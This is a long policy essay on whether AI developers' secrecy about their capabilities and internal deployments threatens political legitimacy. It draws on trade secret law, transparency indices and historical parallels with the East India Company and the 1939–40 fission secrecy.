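# When corporate secrecy about AI capabilities becomes a threat to political legitimacy

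## Trade secrets, political legitimacy and what AI developers disclose

Corporate secrecy about AI capabilities occurs when AI companies withhold from outsiders what their systems can do, how they use those systems themselves, and how fast their research is moving. Much of it is ordinary business confidentiality, like a manufacturer keeping its formulas secret, and the law helps companies when an employee or a rival steals such secrets. It becomes a political matter when what a company keeps secret could change the balance of power within or between countries, because citizens and their governments are then subject to power they had no part in granting and cannot question. This mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

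### The legal bargain behind a trade secret

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. The United States' Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and the European Union's directive of the same year both rest on these elements, in slightly different words. A method that engineers in the field already know, or could easily look up, does not qualify. Reasonable steps can include locked rooms, passwords or confidentiality agreements, and a firm that leaves its formula on a public web page loses the claim. A soft drink recipe can qualify, and so can the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training adjusts, which together make up the model), the method engineers used to train it, or a plan for dividing computer chips among research teams.

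A patent requires the inventor to publish the invention. In return, the state lets the inventor stop everyone else from using it, usually for twenty years from the filing date, including people who later invent the same thing independently. The holder of a trade secret doesn't have to publish or register anything, and the protection has no fixed end date, but it covers only theft, bribery, breach of confidence and similar wrongs. A rival who discovers the same thing independently, or who buys the product and takes it apart, may use the result. This risk helps make the protection tolerable for everyone else, since competitors tend to learn secrets about products by honest means eventually. Part of this check disappears when a company never sells an AI model, because outsiders cannot buy it and take it apart, though they may still find the same techniques themselves.

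Trade secret protection has exceptions, including one for employees who confidentially report suspected crimes to officials. But the basic test for whether something is a trade secret doesn't consider what the holder could do to other people with the information. A judge looks at its commercial value and the steps taken to keep it secret.

### Rightful power and accepted power

Political legitimacy is the quality that makes the exercise of power over people rightful. Social scientists often use the word differently. Following the German sociologist Max Weber, many call a regime legitimate when the people under it believe in its right to rule, which a survey could in principle establish. Political philosophers mostly want to know whether the ruler really has that right, which no survey can settle. A regime can easily have one kind of legitimacy without the other. People also put up with power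 out of habit or fear, or because they do not know that anyone is exercising it. Secrecy can keep them from knowing, and their failure to object to a power they have never heard of is not evidence that it is legitimate in either sense.

In democratic accounts, legitimacy depends on authorisation and accountability. People authorise a power when they or their elected representatives grant it in advance and set its limits. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor must explain its decisions to the forum, which can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Voters need both because an election cannot anticipate every decision the winners will take, and a later check means little if nobody entitled to speak for the governed ever set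 the limits.

Secrecy undermines the first step of accountability, information, and the later steps depend on it. But it need not destroy legitimacy altogether. Democracies keep intelligence operations and weapons designs secret, and they usually try to maintain accountability by letting a few outsiders, such as a legislative committee or a judge, see what the public cannot.

Most companies, such as bakeries, need no political mandate because their customers can go elsewhere. Legitimacy becomes a concern when a company uses a secret system to govern people who cannot leave. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Sonia Katyal describes a case from West Virginia, where a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm in the state's Medicaid programme, which pays for the care of poor and disabled people. Funding for a twenty-seven-year-old woman with severe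 developmental disabilities fell from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home. She sued, and the court agreed that the vendor's failure to provide any information about the factors in the algorithm created an unacceptable risk of arbitrary decisions.

The court could intervene because the algorithm determined a public benefit, and the constitutional guarantee of due process binds the state. Katyal points out that private companies can often avoid obligations that bind a government. A developer that uses a powerful model for its own research does not cut anyone's public benefits, so a judge has no comparable grounds to intervene, however much the research may matter to people outside the company.

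### What developers publish and what they keep back

Frontier developers publish a good deal. With a new model there usually comes a system card (some companies call it a model card), a document that reports how the model performed in tests of ability and of danger and which safeguards the company applied. Safety frameworks set out in advance which dangers the company will test for and how it will respond. Risk reports, a newer form, assess how much danger a company's models pose, including the danger from its own use of them. For its report on sabotage by AI models, Anthropic gave internal documents to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and answered its questions, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

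The companies write these documents themselves, mostly by choice, although California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework. When disclosure is voluntary, companies can publish late or not at all, and they can change what they have promised. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers raised the delay. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

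AI developers usually keep back information about the state of their own work, including the models they have not released. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on models that stay inside the laboratories, gives the example of an OpenAI system that had reached gold-medal level at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be available to the public for months. Companies also rarely say how they divide their computing power, especially how much of it goes to running AI for their own research. Charnock and colleagues explain that companies withhold these figures because competitors could use them to see where a company is heading, and because a sudden rise could push those competitors to race. Companies disclose only fragments about how fast their research is moving and how much of that speed they owe to their own AI. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed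 that its staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from its Mythos Preview model, but the company chose when to disclose this and which measure to use. DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Washington make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

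The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes the most recent independent measure of openness that covers the main frontier developers. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published this edition in July 2026. It graded nine companies in six categories, including information sharing, which has ten indicators.

| Developer | Information sharing | Overall |
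|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | D- | F |

Seven researchers and governance experts set the grades from public data and what the companies told them, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. Information sharing was the best of the six categories for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A letter grade does not show which facts a company withheld, so an older and more detailed measure is more useful for that question.

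*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), compiled by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores thirteen companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that others can build on. Companies get one point for each of 100 items of information that they disclose well enough. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, Mistral 18, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36.

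The drop from 58 overstates the change. The researchers made several tests stricter and replaced or revised most of the list, leaving only nine items unchanged. They also had to assemble the files on Anthropic and Mistral themselves, whereas both companies had prepared their own in 2024. Still, some of the decline is real. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Fewer companies took part, too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that 30% of those approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

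Of the 100 items, 34 concern the data, computing power and money that go into a model, and how the company allocates computing power among its teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of those 34 points. Wan and colleagues scored each company on one flagship model it had already released, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. A company could therefore have kept a much stronger unreleased model entirely secret and lost few points, if any.

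### Use inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that made it, whether or not outsiders can use it. Some writers, including Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reserve the term for models that only the company can use. Charnock and colleagues reject this restriction because a model that is also on sale may still do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing code or generating training data for its successor. They count a model as internally deployed when it does work that materially shapes the developer's research or infrastructure.

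Customers get a version of a model that refuses harmful requests and acts only through a narrow, logged interface. Employees may work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it read the company's code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Kwon and Casper's main point is that internal use now shapes later products, so a company that sells only harmless models may still be making private choices that determine what the rest of the world will face, and when. OpenAI has stated the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which would do its research inside the company long before anyone outside could judge the results.

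Outsiders have little chance of noticing a model that a company uses only internally. When a company sells a model, users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors evaluate it, but a model in internal use produces none of these signals. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit their trial protocols before and during testing. They describe the result for AI as circular, because a regulator needs information to oversee companies, and only oversight could compel companies to provide it.

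In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, in what Charnock and colleagues call the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across companies. Earlier, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, which is decent evidence that outsiders notice things insiders miss. But the companies invited METR, and it has no legal power over them.

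### Hidden from whom

The consequences of corporate secrecy depend on whether a company hides a fact from its rivals, a government or the public. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) make a related complaint about disclosure, that companies rush to publish without first asking who will read the result and what decision it should inform. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, whose disclosure recommendations the article discusses, but the point does not depend on them. One of their examples is a regular Anthropic report on misuse of its models, written for governments, security teams and other developers. The report covers customers who did harm, so these readers have to look elsewhere for information about the company's own use of its models.

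Trade secret law exists to let companies hide techniques from rivals, and the loss falls mostly on competitors, who can try to catch up. Hiding a capability from a government is more serious, because officials cannot legislate for, defend against or prepare for a danger they do not know exists. This does not oblige companies to publish what they have built. AI Frontiers argues that the United States should require companies to tell it about their strongest internal systems and should also help shield those systems from competitors, hackers and hostile states. The secrecy then has a public purpose, since a stolen model capable of automating research could do far more damage than a stolen recipe. Pressure has been growing in Washington, where the White House task force on advanced AI gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, as reported by Hashim, Irwin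 and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

Disclosing information only to a government may not be enough for political legitimacy. If officials know what a developer disclosed and voters do not, voters cannot hold officials to account for what they did with the information. A company that briefs only its own government also leaves other countries uninformed, though its models may affect them just as much. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a general summary and giving regulators and trusted evaluators the details through secure channels. This is a sensible compromise, but they acknowledge two gaps. Outsiders would find it hard to check what a developer reports, and developers will decide which facts belong in which channel until someone works that out.

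A firm may keep a recipe secret, but trade secret law does not establish when a firm must not hide a power, because the law was not designed to measure power. Theories of legitimacy offer limited help because they mostly concern governments. One way forward is to examine particular cases of concealment, old and new, and ask the same four questions about each.

- What did the holder hide? A training method and the ability to break into foreign computer networks may sit in the same locked file, yet they are very different things to keep from people. It matters too whether outsiders at least knew that there was something to ask about.
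- From whom did the holder hide it: rivals, a government, the public, or all of them?
- For how long? A few weeks of safety testing before a release leave others time to respond. Several years may not, if the holder's advantage grows in the meantime.
- Who could have overruled the decision to hide it? The candidates include a board, a regulator, a court and a legislature, and sometimes there is nobody.

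The questions apply to an eighteenth-century trading company, to physicists in 1939 and to a developer with an unreleased model. The answers cannot be added up into a score. A firm can hide a formula from its rivals for a century without harming anyone, but withholding information from a government for a few months could be enough to do lasting damage.

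## The East India Company before Parliament, 1772 to 1784

The East India Company was a trading corporation with a monopoly of English trade with Asia, granted by royal charter in 1600. For a century and a half it mainly shipped silver out and brought spices, cloth and tea home. It also kept soldiers to guard its trading posts. In 1757 those soldiers defeated the Nawab of Bengal, the province's ruler, at Plassey, and the Company began to choose his successors. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, still the nominal overlord of much of India, granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa, in return for a promised £260,000 a year. The Company could now use tax revenue from these provinces to buy Indian goods.

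Parliament had never voted to let the Company rule Bengal. In 1759 Robert Clive, the victor of Plassey, wrote to the elder William Pitt urging the Crown to take over. Chandra (1932) recounts in *The Relations Between the Court of Directors and the Board of Commissioners* that Pitt agreed Bengal should not stay with the Company, but feared that a king with Bengal's revenues would endanger liberty at home, and let the matter rest. When the Commons inquired in 1766 and 1767, the result was a bargain over money. The Company kept its territories and paid the state £400,000 a year, and Parliament capped its dividend.

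### How Parliament opened the books

The bargain was based on a large surplus that the Company did not have. The Company fought a costly war against Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore, which ended in 1769 on his terms, and in 1770 famine devastated Bengal. The directors still kept declaring dividends of 12 and 12.5 per cent. Shareholders and MPs who judged the Company by its dividend had little reason for alarm until July 1772, when the directors admitted that the Company was more than a million pounds short of what it needed immediately. In August they asked the prime minister, Lord North, for help.

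A select committee of the Commons under Colonel John Burgoyne was already at work. The catalogue entry in the British Library's *Nature, State, and Condition of the East India Company* lists its subjects, from charters and treaties to the Company's accounts and its control of its employees. The members admitted at the start of the House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee* that they could not get through them all. Once the Company asked for money, it could not easily refuse to show its accounts. In November the Commons added a secret committee, a group of MPs who examined the Company's affairs in private, and it reported quickly. In December Parliament stopped the Company from sending a costly team of supervisors to India. The committee's proceedings were secret, but the accounts that the directors had supplied soon came out as a pamphlet with an address to the public dated 21 December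 1772, according to the Grub Street Project's *The present state of the English East-India Company's affairs*.

In 1773 the Company petitioned for a loan of £1.5 million, and Parliament attached conditions. North suggested that the Indian territories belonged to the state. The Company replied that its political authority was a kind of property, which Parliament had no right to touch. Several MPs defended its charter, including Edmund Burke, who ten years later made the best-known argument against the Company's independence. North dropped the question of ownership and settled for supervising the Company.

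### Letters to ministers

The Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general and four councillors over Bengal and made them report everything they did to the directors in London. Under the amended bill in Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act*, the directors had fourteen days after a letter arrived to copy the passages on revenue to the Treasury, and those on civil and military affairs to a secretary of state. Letters about trade could stay private. This was an early attempt to separate a firm's business secrets from its exercise of power by sorting its letters by subject, and the directors decided which passages belonged to which subject.

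The duty didn't work well. In 1783 another select committee, with Burke as its leading member, examined why. Its Ninth Report, now in Burke's *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke, Vol. 08*, is partisan, written by men who wanted the Company reformed, but its diagnosis is precise. Ministers saw the letters from India but not the orders the directors sent back, so they could not tell how the Company was responding. They had no power to delay or hasten an order, and no specific duty to act. The committee judged that Parliament knew nothing of the true state of British government in India between 1773 and 1782, and that even ministers knew little. India came before the House two or three times in those years, and members mainly discussed how much money the state could take from the Company's profits. The public thought that the Company and its Indian subjects were flourishing.

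The committee also blamed the language of the records. Members of Parliament received the information but found the names, offices and types of landholding so unfamiliar that they gave up hope of understanding them and left Indian affairs to the people who did.

Some decisions left no paper to disclose. In a Commons speech on 1 December 1783, reproduced by Project Gutenberg, Burke described how Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, went to Benares intending to extract £400,000 to £500,000 from its ruler. The council's minutes gave a completely different purpose for the journey, and Hastings confided the real one to a colleague in conversation. Burke added that officials in India were deliberately withholding at least half of the most important papers. He gave no count and was arguing for a bill, so the fraction is best read as an accusation. The Benares case is better evidence because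 Burke drew on the colleague's account of the conversation.

Without the disclosures of the 1772 inquiries, Parliament would probably not have passed the Regulating Act. Further inquiries in the early 1780s persuaded the Commons to resolve that Hastings, the governor-general, should be recalled. The directors agreed, but the shareholders refused, and he stayed because Parliament had not given itself the power to remove him. Many of those shareholders had returned from India with fortunes, and the Act gave larger holdings more votes.

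### Burke on power as a trust

Burke's speech supported a bill by Charles James Fox, then a secretary of state, to hand the Company's government of India to seven commissioners chosen by Parliament. Opponents called the bill an attack on chartered rights, the same charge Burke had made against North's proposals in 1773. He now began by conceding that the Company had bought its rights honestly, and that they included a revenue of £7 million a year, an army of sixty thousand men and power over the lives of thirty million people.

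Burke distinguished charters that restrain power, such as Magna Carta, from the Company's charter, which created power and a monopoly. He argued that no one is born with a right to rule others or to exclude them from a trade. Because such powers are artificial and reduce people's natural equality, they can be justified only if their holders use them for the benefit of the people subject to them. Every power of this kind is therefore "in the strictest sense a trust", and its holder must account for how he has used it and loses it if he departs far enough from its purpose. The Company owed this account to Parliament, the source of its powers. Burke said that Parliament had sold the Company "our authority, not our control", and that if it failed to act, it would share the guilt for what the Company did.

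Burke also limited when Parliament could take away a chartered power. He wanted proof that the object at stake was important, that the abuse was great and habitual, and that the Company could not cure it from within. On this view, anyone who holds such a power has a duty to account for it from the start, even though confiscation requires proof of abuse. This distinction answers a common defence of secrecy, that nobody has shown any wrongdoing. A trustee must open the books even if nobody suspects him, because without them there may never be any proof.

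The argument has a gap, though, because it makes the Company answer to Parliament for the good of Indians, who elected nobody to Parliament and had no standing there. Burke spoke for them passionately, but they could not correct or dismiss him.

### The Board of Control

The Commons passed Fox's bill, but the Lords rejected it under pressure from the king. The younger William Pitt became prime minister as a result and passed a milder bill in 1784. It left trade and the appointment of employees to the directors and put the rest under a new Board of Control of up to six privy councillors, including the chancellor of the exchequer and a secretary of state. According to Foster's *The India Board (1784-1858)* (1917), the Board could read all the Company's papers, and the directors could not send a dispatch on government or revenue without its approval. The Board could also demand a draft on any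 such subject and write the dispatch itself if the directors delayed.

Pitt's India Act of 1784 repaired the main defects of the 1773 Act. Ministers saw the letters sent to and from India, could change them, and had to justify Indian policy to Parliament. But the Act also added secrecy. Pitt's draft had allowed the Board to send secret orders on any matter of government without telling the directors. According to Chandra, the directors protested that this would destroy their power, and Pitt limited such orders to war and peace. These would go through a Secret Committee of three directors, who could not tell their colleagues what the orders contained. Ministers thus gained control over the Company's most dangerous decisions, while most of its directors, the shareholders and the public could no longer see them.

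Everyday business also moved out of view. The law gave the Board only fourteen days to return a draft, which was too short, so the Company began sending drafts unofficially first, and the two sides settled their differences at that stage. In 1852 the Company's secretary testified that the Board altered no more than 5 per cent of the drafts it received officially. Anyone who read only the official record would have thought that ministers hardly interfered. For about two years the Board also sent the king copies of everything, until someone noted that the papers were "too voluminous".

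The reform didn't stop conquest, which the Act of 1784 had declared contrary to the wish and honour of the nation. Lord Mornington sat on the Board of Control from 1793 to 1797, then as governor-general greatly enlarged the Company's territory by war. Better information gave ministers control of the Company, and they used that control for their own purposes. The state had shared in the Company's gains since 1767, so the people reading its letters had a reason to overlook how it made its money.

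### The company as a government

Burke treated the Company as a government because it plainly was one. Some recent political theorists argue that ordinary firms are governments too. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with sanctions. She calls a government private when its workings are treated as none of its subjects' business, so that they have no say in them and no standing to demand an account of them. An absolute monarchy is private in this sense. Her main example is the American workplace, where an employer can usually dismiss people for almost any reason, including what they say or do in their own time.

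The Company in Bengal fits the definition almost perfectly. The laws of 1773 and 1784 made its government less private towards ministers, but not towards the people who paid its taxes.

In *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), the American political theorist David Ciepley argues that investors cannot create a corporation merely by making contracts with one another. Only public law can create a legal person that owns the assets in its own name, keeps them out of reach of the investors' personal creditors and outlives its founders. Ciepley therefore describes corporations as a kind of franchise government, whose managers exercise authority under a public grant. A charter was a rare favour in 1600, whereas today anyone can incorporate by filing a form. This weakens the idea that a company owes the public something special in return, but the legislature still has the right to set conditions, because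 the corporate form exists only through law.

Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras defend the firm-state analogy in *In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (2016). The argument, which goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, is that if people who must obey a state's decisions are entitled to a share in making them, people who must obey a firm's decisions should be too. Some reply that a firm belongs to its shareholders. Landemore and Ferreras answer that shareholders own shares, which carry certain rights, but not the firm itself or the people in it. Ferreras has proposed firms with two chambers, one for investors and one for workers, that would both have to approve major decisions.

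### Applying the theory to AI developers

A frontier developer has power over its staff, its customers and everyone else, and the theories deal best with the staff. Employees take orders and can lose their jobs, so Anderson's definition applies to them directly. But a workers' chamber at an AI company would give votes to engineers who often own shares in the company and have their own reasons to keep its techniques secret. The chamber might make the company a fairer employer, but outsiders would know no more than before.

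The company writes the rules its customers are subject to, and can change them. In mid-2026 researchers criticised Anthropic for a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems, and Anthropic reversed it. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a company in this position can come to see itself as the governor of a technology as well as its builder. He thinks Anthropic was wrong to assume that the decision was its own to make. He is campaigning for a publicly supported research commons to rival the private laboratories, which would give researchers an alternative but would not reveal what those laboratories keep secret. His complaint about silence is the stronger part of his case, because customers cannot object to a restriction, or leave over it,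 if they don't know about it.

Most of the people whom an unreleased model might affect neither work for the developer nor buy from it. They might depend on a hospital whose computers the model could break into, or live in a country whose rivals get access to it first. The developer gives them no orders, so it does not govern them in Anderson's strict sense, and they get no vote under the firm-state analogy. Theorists who object to domination would say that mere exposure to such power wrongs them. Burke's argument fits their case better because it depends on what a power does to people, whether or not they belong to the organisation that holds it.

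Burke's argument does not fully cover AI developers, because no parliament gave them a monopoly or a province to rule. Ciepley's account can fill part of this gap. Public law creates the corporate form, so a legislature is entitled to attach duties to it. But this is equally true of an incorporated bakery, so the case for heavier duties on a frontier developer has to rest on how much power it holds and how few of the people affected can refuse that power.

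Four modest standards follow: notice, reasons, contestation and audit. The Company's history helps to show what each would need in practice.

Notice means telling people, or a public body that acts for them, about a power over them before its holder makes serious use of it. The notice can be general. Parliament could have learned in 1771 that the Company was running out of money without learning the price it paid for silk.

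When the Board of Control altered a dispatch, it had to give the directors its reasons in writing. A developer that keeps a significant capability secret could likewise record why, for how long and who agreed to it, and give that record to someone entitled to question it. This would also make it harder to take such decisions the way Hastings took his at Benares.

To contest a decision, people need somewhere to take a complaint and must be able to make it reasonably safely. The directors could appeal to the king's council over the Board's powers, and courts settled two of their disputes. Indians had much less protection. Nandakumar, a Bengali official who had accused Hastings of taking bribes, was hanged for forgery in 1775 after the new Supreme Court sentenced him. Burke's committee thought that one such case would deter more complainants than many favourable judgments could encourage.

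An audit differs from a report because the auditor, rather than the company, chooses the papers. Under the Act of 1773 ministers received extracts that the directors had selected, while the Act of 1784 let them read whatever they liked. Auditors also need the training to understand what they read, and some distance from the profits. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) draws on the European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz to make a similar point about AI. Governments buy policing and security technology from the companies they are supposed to oversee and are often reluctant to reveal how it works, while trade secret law shields the companies from public review. An auditor who reports only to the company's largest customer is in much the same position as the Treasury after 1767.

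None of this requires an AI company to hold elections or publish its methods. The Board of Control had no say over commerce, and the Company kept its commercial business through decades of close political supervision.

### Objections

Anderson argues that being able to leave a firm does not make its rulers accountable when leaving is hard, and that nobody would excuse Mussolini on the ground that Italians could emigrate. The objection that people can leave still has force for AI researchers, whom rival companies compete to hire, but almost none for outsiders, who never joined. Some people in India did manage to leave. Burke described crowds fleeing the province of Oudh while troops guarded the frontier to keep them in. But moving away does not take anyone out of reach of an AI model that can attack computer networks.

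Burke applied his principle to commercial privileges as well as political power, so a company whose secret decisions put strangers at risk may owe them an explanation even if it has never given them an order. Unlike states, companies claim no right to be obeyed and ask only that people keep their contracts. Hastings claimed "implicit and unreserved obedience" from landholders on pain of death, and no AI developer claims anything like it. This is a good reason not to call an AI developer a government of the general public, and it weakens the case for giving the public votes in it, but it does not remove the duty to account.

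Veitch himself argues that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that neither courts nor states, democratic or authoritarian, can hold to account, which would make all such standards too late. But his argument concerns systems that act independently of the people who built them. Executives and directors still decide whether to keep a model secret, and a court can summon them.

The most serious difference is that the Company held 281,412 square miles of territory and had an army, and could tax, imprison and kill, while AI developers have no territory or army. Its case therefore cannot show that a developer with a strong unreleased model is already a comparable danger, and any duty based on 1784 should depend on evidence of what the model can do. But territory and soldiers made the Company easier to supervise, because it was well known in London that it ruled Bengal and should be questioned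 about it. Parliament got answers only when the Company ran out of money and had to ask it for a loan. A developer with willing investors does not need such a loan, so a legislature that wants to see its records needs the legal power to demand them before a crisis begins.

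## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942: scientists who kept a discovery from rivals and told a government

In 1939 a few physicists in New York found a possible route to a bomb far more powerful than any that existed. Unlike the East India Company, which opened its books when it needed a loan, they took the news to the United States government before anyone there had asked, while trying to keep the details from Nazi Germany. Most of them worked at universities, and no law required them to do either thing. If private people are ever right to conceal a discovery that could change the balance between states, these physicists probably were.

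### Szilard's secret patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left Berlin in 1933, soon after Hitler took power. In London that year he realized that if some element gave off two neutrons (uncharged particles from the atomic nucleus) whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, creating a growing nuclear chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934. He had read an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he did not want the idea to become public. British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the Crown and have it kept secret, and Szilard (1968) explained in *Reminiscences* that he saw no other way to stop publication. The War Office turned the patent down in October 1935, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, but the Admiralty accepted it a few months later. Szilard took no payment, and the patent stayed secret until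 1949.

Szilard's patent contained little worth hiding. On his blog Restricted Data, Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, finds neither a bomb nor a workable reactor in the text. Szilard knew of no element that behaved as he needed, so he relied on reactions in carbon and beryllium and on heavier kinds of neutron that nobody had observed. Wellerstein thinks officials were reasonable to ignore the patent. He also told Katja Grace (2014), in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard mainly wanted to get the authorities interested and did not expect a patent to stop the Germans.

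Szilard proposed a wider scheme to the head of physics at Oxford in 1935, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only among themselves. His colleagues thought that a chain reaction was unworkable and that scientific secrecy was improper, and nothing came of the proposal.

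### One refusal in Paris

At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, a process now called fission. Szilard, by then in New York, saw that uranium might be his missing element if each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits.

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had the same thought but put the chance at about ten per cent. When Szilard asked for secrecy, Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls their colleague Isidor Rabi replying that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

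On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) in Paris, whose laboratory was the most likely to make the same discovery. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed to hold back their results. No cable came for weeks, and a letter that Fermi sent Joliot two days after Szilard's did not mention secrecy. The French team assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in the journal *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

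Szilard and Fermi had separately found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but gave way because he thought the majority should decide. When they learned of the French article, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, since they could read his results and he could not read theirs.

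On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled the terms to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists agreed, and so did a laboratory in Washington that had also detected neutrons. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, agreed too, although he doubted that anyone could keep the secret.

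Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had reported the Washington laboratory's work in February. This was partly a misunderstanding, since the neutrons that laboratory had found were delayed and too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled to explain, but Joliot answered that he would publish, and on 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, then decided that the Americans should publish as well.

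Joliot explained himself to Szilard in a letter of 19 April. He accepted an agreement in principle, but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. His objection was a good one, because a physicist who kept quiet while someone else published would lose the credit, perhaps lose funding, and protect nothing. Each laboratory therefore had to trust all the others. Weart adds that the French had heard of the plan only from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. Suspicion also affected Pegram's decision. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that they had leaked, but Szilard had told the man and sworn him to secrecy.

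Weart traces official research programmes in Britain and Germany to the French article, which prompted scientists in both countries to alert their governments. Fission itself was public, so some of them might have done so later anyway.

### Telling the president

Soon after the Columbia results, Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton, told the others that the matter was too serious for them to handle alone and the government had to know. He telephoned the Navy, and Fermi went to Washington to brief a committee. The committee took no action, and a Navy adviser called a colleague afterwards to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist.

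That summer Szilard worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, so he and Wigner went to see Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen. Einstein was ready to write to a Belgian minister, but Wigner insisted on giving the State Department a chance to object before he did. Szilard then met Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal, and Sachs offered to carry a letter directly to the president. In the letter of 2 August 1939, reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium had become probable, and urged the administration to watch developments and act quickly if necessary.

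Sachs delivered Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in October. Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee promised $6,000, mainly for graphite, and then did very little. By February 1940 Szilard had lost patience. He wrote a paper on how to make a chain reaction with uranium and graphite, sent it to the *Physical Review* with a request to delay printing, and arranged for Einstein to warn the White House that it would appear unless the government intervened. At the committee's next meeting, in April, Szilard raised the question of secrecy, and an admiral suggested that the physicists might censor themselves.

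Wellerstein thinks that historians make too much of Einstein's letter. In his account, the turning point for the American programme came in 1941, when British scientists sent Washington a report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Briggs, who received the report, did not share it, and the Americans who mattered learned its conclusions only when a British emissary came to find out what had happened.

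### The censorship of 1940

In the spring of 1940 Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, proved suitable. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram came to agree with Szilard and persuaded Fermi to withhold it. Later that year German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never had enough of it. Weart judges that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

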